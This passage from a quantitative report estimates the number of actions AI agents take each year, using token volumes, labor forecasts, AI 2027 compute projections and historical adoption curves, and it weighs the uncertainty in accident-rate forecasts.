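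Fifty actions per human-equivalent hour is plausible for programming. TraceLab's agents made 155 tool calls per agent-hour, which is about 52 per human-equivalent hour if they did three human-equivalent hours of work in that time, as guessed earlier. At 50, the central token-based estimate of 2.2 trillion actions a year corresponds to 44 billion human-equivalent hours, or 2.2% of all knowledge workers' time.

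### Why METR's time horizon is not a task length

An accident rate per task requires a task length, and the best-known candidate is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. METR estimates that this horizon is at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

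If the mean task took 16 hours instead of one, the 100 billion hours would amount to 6.25 billion tasks. If the analyst still assumed 50 actions per task, the estimate would fall from 5 trillion actions to about 310 billion.

Using the horizon as the task length is an error because the horizon is the length of task a model can complete half the time, while the formula needs the length of the tasks people assign. Few people would assign an agent a 16-hour task with only a 50% chance of success. A lot of work is also short however capable the agent is. A better model doesn't change how long a refund would take a clerk. Claude Code's median turn lasts 45 seconds, which also suggests that tasks are much shorter than the horizon, although one task may take several turns.

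The error grows as models improve. Each doubling of the horizon would halve the estimated number of tasks, wrongly implying that better agents do less.

The formula also needs the mean task length, not the median. Suppose 95 of every 100 tasks would take a person six minutes and the other five would take ten hours. The median is six minutes, but the mean is about 36 minutes because the five long tasks contain 84% of the hours. Dividing 100 billion hours by the mean gives 168 billion tasks, while dividing by the median gives a trillion.

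### Automatable hours and automated hours

The most-quoted estimates of automated working hours describe what technology could do. Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) estimate in the McKinsey report *Agents, robots, and us* that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of American working hours, with agents covering 44% and robots 13%. This is their late scenario, and their early scenario gives 65%. They include technology that has only worked in a laboratory. They also say the estimate is not a forecast of job losses and adoption may take decades.

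If 160 million Americans work 2,000 hours a year each, 44% of their time is about 141 billion hours. At 50 actions an hour, that would be 7 trillion actions, three times the central estimate for the whole world today. To estimate what agents actually do, an analyst needs two more factors:

**hours done by AI agents = total hours × automatable share × share adopted × share done by AI agents**

The last factor is needed because Yee and colleagues use "agents" for all technology that does non-physical work, including software without any AI. A payroll program, for example, can save a clerk an hour without making any tool calls. If companies had automated a tenth of the automatable hours and AI agents did half of that work, agents would do 7 billion hours of work and take 350 billion actions, a twentieth of the first estimate.

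Adoption can lag far behind what is possible. Yee and colleagues point out that electricity took more than 30 years to spread, and that only about one company in five ran most of its applications in the cloud in 2023, though the technology had been widely available since the mid-2000s. By their figures, non-physical work makes up 65% of American work hours, and agents could cover 44% of all hours, or about two thirds of the non-physical work. If the same share holds for knowledge workers worldwide, the 5% of their hours automated in the worked example is about 7% of what agents could do.

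At the midpoint of a McKinsey scenario that includes adoption, agents and robots generate about $2.9 trillion a year in the United States by 2030. If an hour of work is worth $50 (an invented figure), that equals 58 billion hours, or 2.9 trillion actions if agents did all of the work at 50 actions per hour. But robots would do some of it, and value isn't the same as hours replaced.

### Counting AI workers

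*AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted it to be as plausible as possible for that level of detail. Its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. These copies would match the output of 50 million people working nonstop, or 438 billion human-equivalent hours a year. At 50 actions per human-equivalent hour, they would take about 22 trillion actions a year.

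Dean's more detailed figures are lower. His table for the last quarter of 2027 lists 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens a second. He assumes a human speed of ten words a second, so each copy runs at about 32 times human speed. His average for 2027 is 300,000 copies at 20 times human speed.

| Dean's figure | Human-equivalent hours a year | Actions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million copies at 50 times human speed | 438 billion | 22 trillion |
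| 600,000 copies at about 32 times | 170 billion | 8.5 trillion |
| 300,000 copies at 20 times | 53 billion | 2.6 trillion |

Running more copies on the same chips also means running each one more slowly. Dean calculates that 1,000 of the inference chips he expects in 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. An analyst therefore can't combine the largest number of copies with the highest speed. The slower copies would produce nearly 15 times as much text in total.

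An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person works less than 50 times as fast if it has to wait for programs to run. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, including six minutes of waiting. If the AI has to wait just as long, it needs those six minutes plus about one minute for the rest, so it is only 8.5 times as fast. The estimate of 22 trillion actions would then fall to under 4 trillion.

All of these figures depend on the scenario. Dean says his estimates of chip production and ownership are fairly independent of *AI 2027*, but his estimates of how companies use the chips depend far more on the rapid progress in that scenario. The copies are also one company's AI researchers, so we can't infer from them how many agents would be answering customers or paying invoices.

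The first AIs to match top experts could instead be scarce. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* assumes that such an AI costs ten times as much to run as a human expert, who costs $300 an hour. The developer has $15 million worth of computing power an hour, and an AI can work four times as many hours as a person. That gives

**15,000,000 ÷ 300 ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 human equivalents**

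If each of the 20,000 agents worked 2,000 hours a year and took 50 actions an hour, together they would take 2 billion actions a year. That is about 1/11,000 of the highest figure from *AI 2027*, although both calculations describe a single leading company. The post presents its figure as a rough illustration and predicts that costs will fall quickly, so the number of agents could reach a million within a year. Until then, cheaper and weaker agents would take almost all the actions.

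Epoch AI's economic model of automation shows why "number of AI workers" means little unless the forecaster names the work. *GATE* (2025) calculates the number for each task separately:

**digital workers on a task = computing power assigned to it ÷ computing power needed to match one person**

In Epoch AI's documented default settings, matching one person takes 10¹⁵ operations a year for the easiest task and 10²⁴ for the hardest, after adjusting for improvements in software. The model starts with 10²⁸ operations a year for running AI systems. Using them all for the easiest task would give 10 trillion digital workers, compared with 10,000 for the hardest.

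The model also separates the share of tasks AI can do from the number of digital workers doing each one. In the worked example, automating 5% of tasks gives 100 billion hours only if agents do as much of each task as people did before. If they did ten times as much, the total would be a trillion hours and 50 trillion actions.

GATE's equation is more useful here than its results. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) reports that the model consistently projects enough computing power to automate most tasks within two decades. However, the model assumes that every task eventually becomes automatable, and Epoch advises against treating its results as precise predictions. With default settings, it projects 23% growth in the world economy in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). They also explain that "full automation" in the model means AI could perform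 every task, not that it does. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* adds that the model has over forty parameters and that its optional parts can make it especially unstable.

### What a date can tell

Some forecasts give only the date of a milestone. The AI Futures Project forecasts the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and that this pace would bring the milestone in 2028.

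In a later update, AI Futures Project raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. At a 75% pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The group's forecasts are now conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude any slowdown imposed by governments.

The group has also reduced its reliance on METR's time horizon, because it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. It prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In its simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the time to the milestone is

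**doubling time × log₂[(uplift at the milestone − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]**

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months, which put the milestone about 21 months away. Today's uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4 on average in an April 2026 survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 would put the milestone about 33 months away.

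The milestone could also come much later. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project lowered the model's probability that the automated coder arrives by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. That leaves a 20% chance that it arrives after January 2035 or never.

Converting the automated coder's arrival date into a number of actions requires a forecast of adoption. Suppose programmers worldwide work 60 billion hours a year, companies hand over another tenth of that work to agents each year after the automated coder arrives, and agents take 50 actions for each hour of work they replace. If it arrives in mid-2027, agents would do a quarter of the work by the end of 2029, taking 750 billion actions a year. If it arrives at the start of 2028, they would do a fifth, taking 600 billion. The six-month delay lowers the total by a fifth, while doubling the speed of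 adoption doubles it.

The example also wrongly assumes that agents write no code before the milestone. Agents already take something like 2 trillion actions a year, although the automated coder hasn't arrived, so a late milestone date doesn't imply low volumes until then. The date is mainly a reason to expect growth to speed up around that time.

### Work that nobody was paid to do

Forecasts based on working hours leave out the work agents do that no person did before. An agent can watch an inbox all night, rerun every test after each change to a program, or compare twenty suppliers where an employee would have called three.

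Economists describe this response with the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly demand rises as the price falls. If it is constant,

**new volume = old volume × (old price ÷ new price)^ε**

Suppose the price of the work in the 100 billion automated hours, including the cost of having people check it, falls to a tenth. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, demand rises to about 316 billion hours, and agents take about 16 trillion actions instead of 5 trillion. More than two thirds of those actions would not replace human work. The total stays at 5 trillion with an elasticity of zero, which is roughly right for refunds, and reaches 50 trillion with an elasticity of 1.

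*GATE* lets AI do more of an existing task but leaves out new tasks, a limitation its paper lists. In *AI 2027*, nearly all the AI researchers' work is new, because a million copies at 50 times human speed would equal 219 million full-time employees, far more researchers than any company has.

Many of the extra actions may be look-ups, which, as in the refund example, raise the total without adding consequential actions.

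### Retries and checking

Agents also take actions that produce no additional output. If an agent repeats a task until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance of success, then

**actions per finished task = (actions per attempt + actions spent checking it) ÷ success rate**

If each attempt takes 50 actions plus ten for checking, and 80% of attempts succeed, a finished task takes 75 actions on average. At a 50% success rate, which METR uses to define its horizon, it takes 120. The 100 billion one-hour tasks in the worked example would then take 7.5 or 12 trillion actions instead of 5 trillion, for the same output. In practice, an agent that has failed once is more likely to fail again, and people may give up on a task after the agent has taken actions but before it has finished.

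This correction applies only if the number of actions per attempt comes from clean, successful runs. Logs of real use, such as TraceLab's, already include failed attempts and tests, so dividing by the success rate would count them twice.

A monitor that only reads another agent's output makes no tool calls, so it adds to token counts but not to the number of actions. Dean assumes that companies will monitor about half of what their other models process, using a model that costs a tenth as much to run. Monitoring would then use a twentieth of the computing power spent on customers and research agents. For late 2027, this comes to about 1% of the company's total, although Dean's table has 4%.

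When people check agents' work, the labor saved is less than the work agents do. If an agent does an hour's work and an employee spends 20 minutes reviewing it, the company saves 40 minutes. At that rate, a forecast that AI will save 100 billion hours would imply 150 billion hours of work by agents, or 7.5 trillion actions.

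## Projecting growth from earlier waves of automation

A labor forecast may give the share of work that agents will do in some future year, but an accident forecast also requires the number of actions they will take in the years before that. Some companies' token volumes have recently grown severalfold each year, which can't continue for long. Earlier technologies offer evidence of how far such growth goes before it slows, and how quickly it slows.

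### The S-shaped curve

A new technology usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most of the people who want it have it. The standard formula for this S shape is the logistic curve:

***N*(*t*) = *K* ÷ [1 + (*K*/*N*₀ − 1) × e^(−*rt*)]**

*N*₀ is the volume at the start, *N*(*t*) the volume after *t* years, *K* the ceiling and *r* the speed. Far below the ceiling, the volume multiplies by e^*r* each year. The growth rate falls as the volume rises, reaching half of *r* at half the ceiling. The rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes ln(81) ÷ *r* years, or about 4.4 ÷ *r*.

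Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, offers an explanation for the shape. Some buyers act on their own initiative (innovators) and others follow people who already have the product (imitators). For someone who hasn't bought yet,

**chance of buying this year = *p* + *q* × share who have already bought**

where *p* measures innovation and *q* imitation. If *p* is zero, this gives the logistic curve with *r* equal to *q*. Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. But it covers only first purchases, so it can forecast how many companies will start using agents but not how much they will use them.

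### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

Suppose three volumes start at 1 and initially grow about fourfold a year, but have different ceilings.

| Years from the start | Ceiling of 20 | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 15.4 | 39.3 | 60.2 |
| 5 | 19.6 | 91.2 | 506 |

After one year, the volumes with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 differ by less than 3%, but after five years they differ by more than a factor of five. No token series is accurate enough to show the one-year difference, because even the two Chinese totals for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of 3.6.

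The only sign of a ceiling in the data is slowing growth, which appears late. A volume that initially grows fourfold a year is still growing at a rate of about 3.5-fold a year when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. Quarterly growth in Google's API traffic shows no clear slowdown up to October 2026. This makes a ceiling just above today's volume unlikely, but the figures fit a ceiling of 20 times today's volume about as well as one of 1,000 times.

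### How long earlier technologies took

The classic case is the spread of hybrid corn in the United States. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the use of hybrid seed in each state and farming district, and described each area by a starting date, a speed and a ceiling. In Griliches (1960), *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, a speed of 1.00 means that hybrid seed went from 12% to 88% of the corn acreage in four years, and a speed of 0.5 means that it took eight. Going from 10% to 90% would take 4.4 years at the first speed and 8.8 at the second. Adoption was fastest in and around Iowa.

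Profit explains much of the variation. Hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn nearly everywhere, a gain worth more to farmers with high yields and large fields. Profit also affected the ceilings. By 1959, hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt but only about 30% to 60% in the low-yielding western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas. Griliches notes that the ceilings can move, for example when better hybrids appear.

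Starting dates varied because breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each locality. Parts of Iowa reached 10% in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Combined adoption across such areas rises much more slowly than adoption in any one of them. If two equally large areas each take 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% but start 12 years apart, their combined adoption takes about 15 years to do so and stays near 50% for much of that time. Total agent activity could stall in the same way if agent use in coding approached its ceiling before use in customer service or finance had really begun.

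Factory electrification was much slower. David (1990) reports that electric motors provided less than 5% of the power for driving American factory machines in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reports a share of about 78% by 1929. A logistic curve through the 1899 and 1929 figures, with a ceiling of 100%, takes about 31 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

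At first, many factories replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. Later, they used one motor for each group of machines, and finally one for each machine. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* attributes the main gain to this last stage, because factories could then arrange machines in whatever order suited production.

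AT&T took even longer to replace the telephone operators who connected calls by hand. Mechanical switching was invented in 1889, but AT&T didn't introduce its first dial telephones until 1919, and it made its last conversion in 1978 (Feigenbaum and Gross 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). Dial service reached 32% of the company's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. At that pace, going from 10% to 90% takes about 38 years.

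Connecting calls was one narrow task, but almost everything else in the business depended on it. Operators also helped callers, timed calls and wrote the billing tickets. To automate it, AT&T had to change its telephones, numbers, directories and accounting, and teach customers to dial. Mechanical switching was worthwhile mainly in large markets, where connecting calls by hand became disproportionately complex. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study's sample had at least partly converted, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

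| Technology | What the share measures | Years from 10% to 90% | What slowed it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, at a speed of 1.00 | Corn acreage in one area | 4.4 | Farmers' doubts |
| Hybrid corn, at a speed of 0.5 | Corn acreage in one area | 8.8 | Low profits |
| Factory electrification | Power for driving machines | about 31 | Reorganizing factories |
| Telephone switching | AT&T's network | about 38 | Dependent tasks, small markets |

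Personal computers and the cloud, two more recent technologies, have only one adoption figure each. Personal computers took three years to reach 20% adoption, according to VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*. By McKinsey's count, the cloud had reached only about the same share after nearly two decades, but the two definitions of adoption are very different. Someone who uses a computer once a week can count as a user, while a company counts only if it has moved most of its software to the cloud.

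### More users or more use

The precedents so far measure how widely a technology spread. The number of actions also depends on how much each user does:

**growth in operations = growth in users × growth in operations per user**

Devine gives both the total power capacity for driving factory machines and the electric share, so his data allow this split. The first row of the table uses David's share for 1899. The telephone row uses Feigenbaum and Gross's figures for the American industry.

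| Case | Growth in spread | Growth in use relative to spread | Growth in total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories, 1899–1929 | at least 16 times | 4.4 times | at least 68 times |
| Electric motors in factories, 1929–1953 | at most 1.3 times | 2.4 times | 2.4 to 3.1 times |
| Telephones and calls, 1902–1937 | 10 times | 0.6 times | 6 times |

After 1929, the electric share had little room left to rise, but factories kept installing more power. The second row is based on the assumption that the share did not fall. Capacity doesn't measure use, because motors can stand idle, and how much capacity factories needed depended partly on how they distributed power. Still, an analyst who expected growth to stop when adoption was complete would have missed more than half of the electric capacity in place by 1953.

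Calls per telephone, by contrast, fell by about 40%, probably because households and small businesses that joined later made fewer calls than early subscribers. The same could happen with agents. Companies with the most work to automate have the most reason to start early, so applying their actions per employee to later adopters would overestimate the total.

The closest precedents for growth in agent actions are cases where machines' operations multiplied after adoption had levelled off, such as stock trading. A trading program can submit, change and cancel an order many times before a trade takes place, so an exchange's message traffic can keep growing after nearly every large firm trades by computer. The number of look-ups and tests that agents run can likewise grow without any new customers. Counts of industrial robots are less useful because a robot that welds around the clock counts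 the same as one that runs for an hour a day.

### Generative AI so far

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, uses a quarterly survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The share of employed people who use generative AI for their job rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, the latest figure. In the companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, the share of all adults in that age range who use it for any purpose rose from 44.6% to 61.8% over the same period.

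This is fast by historical standards. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), by the same three economists, finds that generative AI spread at work faster than the personal computer did, counting from each technology's first mass-market product.

The work figures also cover too few years to reveal much about the ceiling, the share of workers who will eventually use generative AI. If the ceiling is 100%, a logistic curve through the first and last figures takes about 15 years to go from 10% to 90% of it. If the ceiling is 60%, the curve takes less than nine years. The two curves are only about five percentage points apart in mid-2028, at 59% and 54% of workers, but by mid-2031 they reach 78% and 59%.

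Such a curve can't reliably show when either technology's adoption began. Extended backwards, the curve with the 100% ceiling puts 10% adoption in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release. The telephone curve puts 10% of AT&T's network on dial around 1918, before the company had any dial telephones. In both cases, the easiest adopters came first and quickly, so the early years are a poor guide to the later ones.

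Use per user has grown more slowly than the number of users. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed people who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, or 1.4-fold, over those seven quarters. The share of working hours spent using it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, or 1.5-fold, so assisted hours per weekly user grew by only about a tenth. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as shallow, reporting that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half.

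Google's API traffic rose 4.6-fold in the year to October 2026, while the share of Americans using generative AI for work rose 1.3-fold in the year to mid-2026. The two figures cover different populations, but heavier use by existing customers probably explains much of the gap. The survey behind the second figure is poorly suited to measuring that kind of growth because it asks people about their own use. A programmer who starts ten agents instead of one still counts as one user, and may report the same number of assisted hours.

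### Will agents spread faster?

Companies need much less new equipment to adopt agents than they did to adopt earlier technologies. A factory had to buy motors, and AT&T had to rewire its exchanges, but a company can run an agent on the computers it already has and pay by the token. The price of a given level of ability has also fallen steeply. Corn breeders had to develop new seed for each district, whereas a model provider can offer an improved model to all its customers on the same day.

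Some of this advantage is smaller than it looks. The equipment is now in data centers, so chip supply can still limit growth. A general-purpose model also has to be adapted to each company, just as different farms needed different hybrids. Someone has to connect the shop's agent to its order system and write down the refund rules. VentureBeat quotes Bick and his co-authors as saying that portability and cost probably explain why generative AI spread faster than the PC at home, but home users don't have to redesign a billing department to adopt it.

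The need to reorganize work is the strongest reason to expect slower growth outside coding. Feigenbaum and Gross distinguish AI applications that fit into existing work, such as fraud detection, from those that need a new system around them. AEI's *To understand AI adoption, focus on the interdependencies* draws the same lesson from AT&T. Bick, Blandin and colleagues' *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that adoption in Europe and the United States is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage workers to use AI. Access to the models alone would not easily explain these differences between firms.

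Users also take time to trust a new technology. Almost no farmers planted all their corn land with hybrid seed the first time they tried it. A farmer whose trial failed lost part of one harvest, but a company may be liable to customers for what its agent does, so it has a reason to start with drafts and look-ups and let agents make payments only later. Once users trust agents, use can grow quickly even without new users. For example, full automatic approval is about twice as common among the most experienced Claude Code users as among beginners.

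These arguments apply to different kinds of work. Coding agents fit into tools that programmers already have, and their work is easy to check. Refunds and payments involve more departments and are harder to reverse. Total actions could therefore grow quickly while consequential actions grow slowly.

### From precedents to a projection

An analyst can turn these precedents into a projection in four steps:

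1. Choose several precedents before calculating what any of them implies, and write down why each one fits. Hybrid corn fits work where people can try an agent on a small part of the job and see the benefit quickly. Electrification fits work that companies have to rearrange to gain much, and telephone switching fits tasks on which many others depend.
2. Set a ceiling and say where it comes from. Agents' estimated 2.2 trillion actions a year correspond to about 2.2% of knowledge workers' hours. If agents could eventually cover two thirds of those hours, the ceiling is about 30 times today's level.
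3. Project the spread and the use separately. The table applies each precedent's speed to the share of hours for three years, then shows the effect of tripling the number of actions for each hour covered. The tripling is a guess, and an analyst should replace it with measurements where they exist.
4. Report the whole spread, with the reason for each precedent beside its result.

| Precedent | Growth in actions over three years, same actions per hour | With three times as many actions per hour |
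|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, at a speed of 1.00 | 12 times | 37 times |
| Hybrid corn, at a speed of 0.5 | 4 times | 12 times |
| Factory electrification | 1.5 times | 4.5 times |
| Telephone switching | 1.4 times | 4.2 times |

From a starting point of 2.2 trillion actions a year, the projections range from about 3 trillion to 81 trillion. If actions instead kept growing as fast as Google's API traffic, they would rise about 97-fold. The lowest projections are unlikely for agent activity as a whole because they would require a sudden slowdown, but they may fit some kinds of work well.

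Different kinds of work can also have different precedents. Suppose half of all actions are in coding and grow 12-fold, while the other half grow 1.5-fold, as with electrification. Total actions would grow nearly sevenfold. If all the consequential actions were in the slower half and remained the same share of it, they would grow 1.5-fold, and a forecast based on total actions would overstate their growth by a factor of 4.5.

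Curves with very different ceilings match a single year's growth almost equally well, so a close fit to the past year is weak evidence for any one precedent. In this example, the analyst should report the full range, growth of 1.4 to 37 times over three years, and narrow it only with evidence about the work itself, such as how many companies have let agents issue refunds without approval.

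## Combining the routes into one estimate

In mid-2026, agents take an estimated 2.2 trillion actions a year, and the central value for the consequential share is 0.8%:

**2.2 trillion × 0.8% ≈ 18 billion consequential actions a year**

That is about 48 million a day. The 0.8% covers actions that appeared irreversible to Claude, so estimating accidents from the 18 billion requires an accident rate per irreversible action. At one serious accident per billion such actions, there would be about 18 a year.

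### Checking the inputs against newer data

No newer measurement replaces any of the four inputs, but a few help to judge them. Mixing two data sets may explain part of the puzzle about China's 2025 figures. According to People's Daily Online's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026), the annual total comes from a survey report, while the daily figures of 100 and 140 trillion come from the National Data Administration. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years*, adds that no independent data was available to verify the daily series. The estimate therefore keeps 500 trillion tokens a day for China, with 140 trillion as the alternative.

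The estimate for countries outside China looks too low. With the agentic shares assumed earlier, China accounts for about 1.8 trillion actions a year and everyone else for only 0.26 trillion. Yet the earlier estimate from customers' spending, which was mostly outside China, was about a trillion. The token sum leaves out Anthropic, ChatGPT and Microsoft's own products, which could explain the gap.

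Combining the two methods, with tokens for China and spending for the rest of the world, gives 2.8 trillion actions a year, or 1.5 trillion using China's official figure of 140 trillion tokens a day. The central estimate of 2.2 trillion lies between these results, so it doesn't need to change.

The 0.8% consequential share is the oldest input. It comes from traffic in late 2025 and early 2026 and may already be out of date. IDC's *The Agent Economy Is Scaling Faster Than It Can Be Metered* (2026) reports a July survey in which 71% of organizations ran agents in IT operations and software development, 43% in customer service and 36% in supply chain and procurement. These are percentages of organizations, not actions, so they don't give a new consequential share. But an agent that orders parts commits its company more often than one that edits code, so the share could be higher if more of the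 actions now come from procurement.

### How the errors multiply

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that each input lies within a given factor of its central value, in either direction.

| Input | Central value | Factor | Range | Contribution to the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed a day | 630 trillion | 1.5 | 420 to 945 trillion | 4% |
| Agentic share | 50% | 1.5 | 33% to 75% | 4% |
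| Tokens per action | 52,000 | 3 | 17,000 to 156,000 | 29% |
| Consequential share | 0.8% | 5 | 0.16% to 4% | 63% |

If the errors are independent and lognormal, meaning that each input is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor, they combine to

**exp √[(ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 5)²] ≈ 7.6**

Dividing and multiplying the central estimate by 7.6 gives a range of about 2.4 billion to 140 billion consequential actions a year. Multiplying the four factors together would give a factor of 34 and a range of 0.5 billion to 600 billion, but reaching either end would require every input to be at its limit and every error to push in the same direction.

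The factor of 1.5 for tokens is too narrow if China's official figure is right, because the worldwide total would then be 2.3 times lower. Using 2.3 raises the combined factor only to 8.7.

Better data is most needed on the consequential share. Narrowing its factor from 5 to 2 would lower the combined factor from 7.6 to 4.1. Perfect knowledge of both the token total and the agentic share would lower it only to 7.0.

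The errors are probably correlated, though. If business agents do more of the work than assumed, agents use fewer tokens per action, which raises the number of actions, and a larger share of those actions is consequential. Two errors that push the result in the same direction, with a correlation of ρ, add 2ρ × ln *f*₁ × ln *f*₂ under the root, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are their factors. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors in tokens per action and in the consequential share would raise the combined factor to 11 and widen the range to 1.6–200 billion.

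Other errors partly cancel because the agentic share and tokens per action tend to rise together. A correlation of 0.5 between those two would alone lower the combined factor to 6.8.

For an accident forecast, the middle of the range is not quite the right number either. The 18 billion is a median, while the expected number of accidents depends on the mean, and high values pull the mean of a lognormal distribution upwards. With these inputs, the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln 7.6 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 1.23, and

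**mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 2.1 × 18 billion ≈ 38 billion**

At one accident per billion consequential actions, the expected number of accidents is 38 a year, although the actual number is more likely to be below 38 than above it. The mean depends heavily on the least certain part of the distribution, so the median is worth reporting too.

### Five routes side by side

| Route | Actions a year | What it includes |
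|---|---|---|
| Token volumes | 2.2 trillion (0.23 to 8 trillion) | Reported tokens, about 80% of them Chinese |
| Direct counts | About 0.1 trillion as a minimum | Salesforce, Workday and a low estimate for Codex |
| Surveys | 0.03 trillion for 2,000 companies, 1.6 trillion for 100,000 | Companies' spending on agents, without consumers |
| Chip supply | 44 to 260 trillion as a maximum | Every chip sold by the end of 2025, with none used for training |
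| Labor forecasts | 5 trillion if agents do 5% of knowledge work | Work that people did before, without new work |

The survey row uses the same IDC survey, in which companies that can see their agent costs spend an average of $117,558 a month on inference and related services. At 9 cents per tool call, that would buy each company about 16 million actions a year. The number of companies that resemble the sample is a guess. The spending also includes services that coordinate agents, and it can rise without any extra actions. IT-Online's *AI-first business processes will dominate by 2029* (2026) reports that, by IDC's count, agent bills have already risen at 20% of enterprises with no change in published prices.

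Adoption rates are even harder to use. IDC's survey found that 95% of enterprises run at least one agent workflow in production. Goldman Sachs puts the share of enterprises using agents below a quarter, according to Wccftech's *Goldman Sachs Bets Big On Agentic AI Boom By 2040*. IDC's percentage includes companies with only one small workflow, so the two figures may reflect similar levels of agent use.

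Averaging the five routes would be a mistake because they give a minimum, a maximum and three estimates of different populations. The direct counts are about one-twentieth of the token estimate because they cover only three companies' products. The labor estimate is higher than the token estimate because it assumes that agents do 5% of knowledge work, and the two would match if that share were 2.2%.

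Spending data miss much of China's activity because Chinese models are priced much lower. 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), a summary of the CAICT report, gives average prices of 13.46 yuan for Chinese models and about 117.8 yuan for typical foreign ones, nearly nine times as much. China's 1.8 trillion actions would cost about $160 billion a year at 9 cents each, but about $18 billion at a ninth of that price, which is easy to overlook in a worldwide spending total.

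### IDC's action forecasts

In December 2025, IDC forecast that agents would take 217 billion actions a day in 2029, or 79 trillion a year. That is 36 times the estimate for mid-2026, and reaching it in three years would require 3.3-fold growth each year. Google's API traffic grew 4.6-fold over the past year, so the forecast is plausible if by "action" IDC means a tool call.

IDC's newer figures make that doubtful. In August 2026, IDC forecast 459 trillion actions a year by 2030, up from 48 billion "today". The 2.2 trillion estimated here is 46 times that starting point, and even the lowest estimate for Codex alone was 81 billion. Starting from 48 billion, actions would have to grow almost 12-fold every year for three years to reach the December forecast, and about tenfold every year for four years to reach the August one.

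The August post also projects 2.5 billion active agents in 2030, nearly 80 times as many as in 2025, which implies about 31 million that year. If those agents took 48 billion actions a year, each would take about four a day, too few to complete the seven-call refund. By 2030, each would take about 500 a day. Either most agents are idle now and will be busy later, or IDC counts more than one tool call as a single action.

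IDC might be counting completed tasks, since the 46-fold gap is close to the 50 actions per task used in earlier examples. But 79 trillion tasks of 50 calls each would be about 4 quadrillion tool calls in 2029. On the most generous assumptions, that is about as many as all the world's chips could then support, with no chips left for chat or training.

IDC's own survey doesn't fit the 48 billion either. At 16 million actions per company, about 3,000 average companies would account for the whole worldwide figure. The estimate can be right only if an average IDC action costs much more than a tool call, very few companies spend as much as those in the survey, or both.

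### What is a TeraToken?

In its December forecast, IDC predicts that agents will consume 3.7 "TeraTokens/Calls" (3.7 trillion units) a day in 2029, and that delivering them will cost more than $68 billion a year. We can test three possible meanings of the unit by dividing this cost by the number of units and actions.

| If one unit is | Each action uses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 17 tokens | $50 per million tokens |
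| One model call | 17 calls | 0.005 cents per call |
| A thousand tokens | 17,000 tokens | 5 cents per million tokens |

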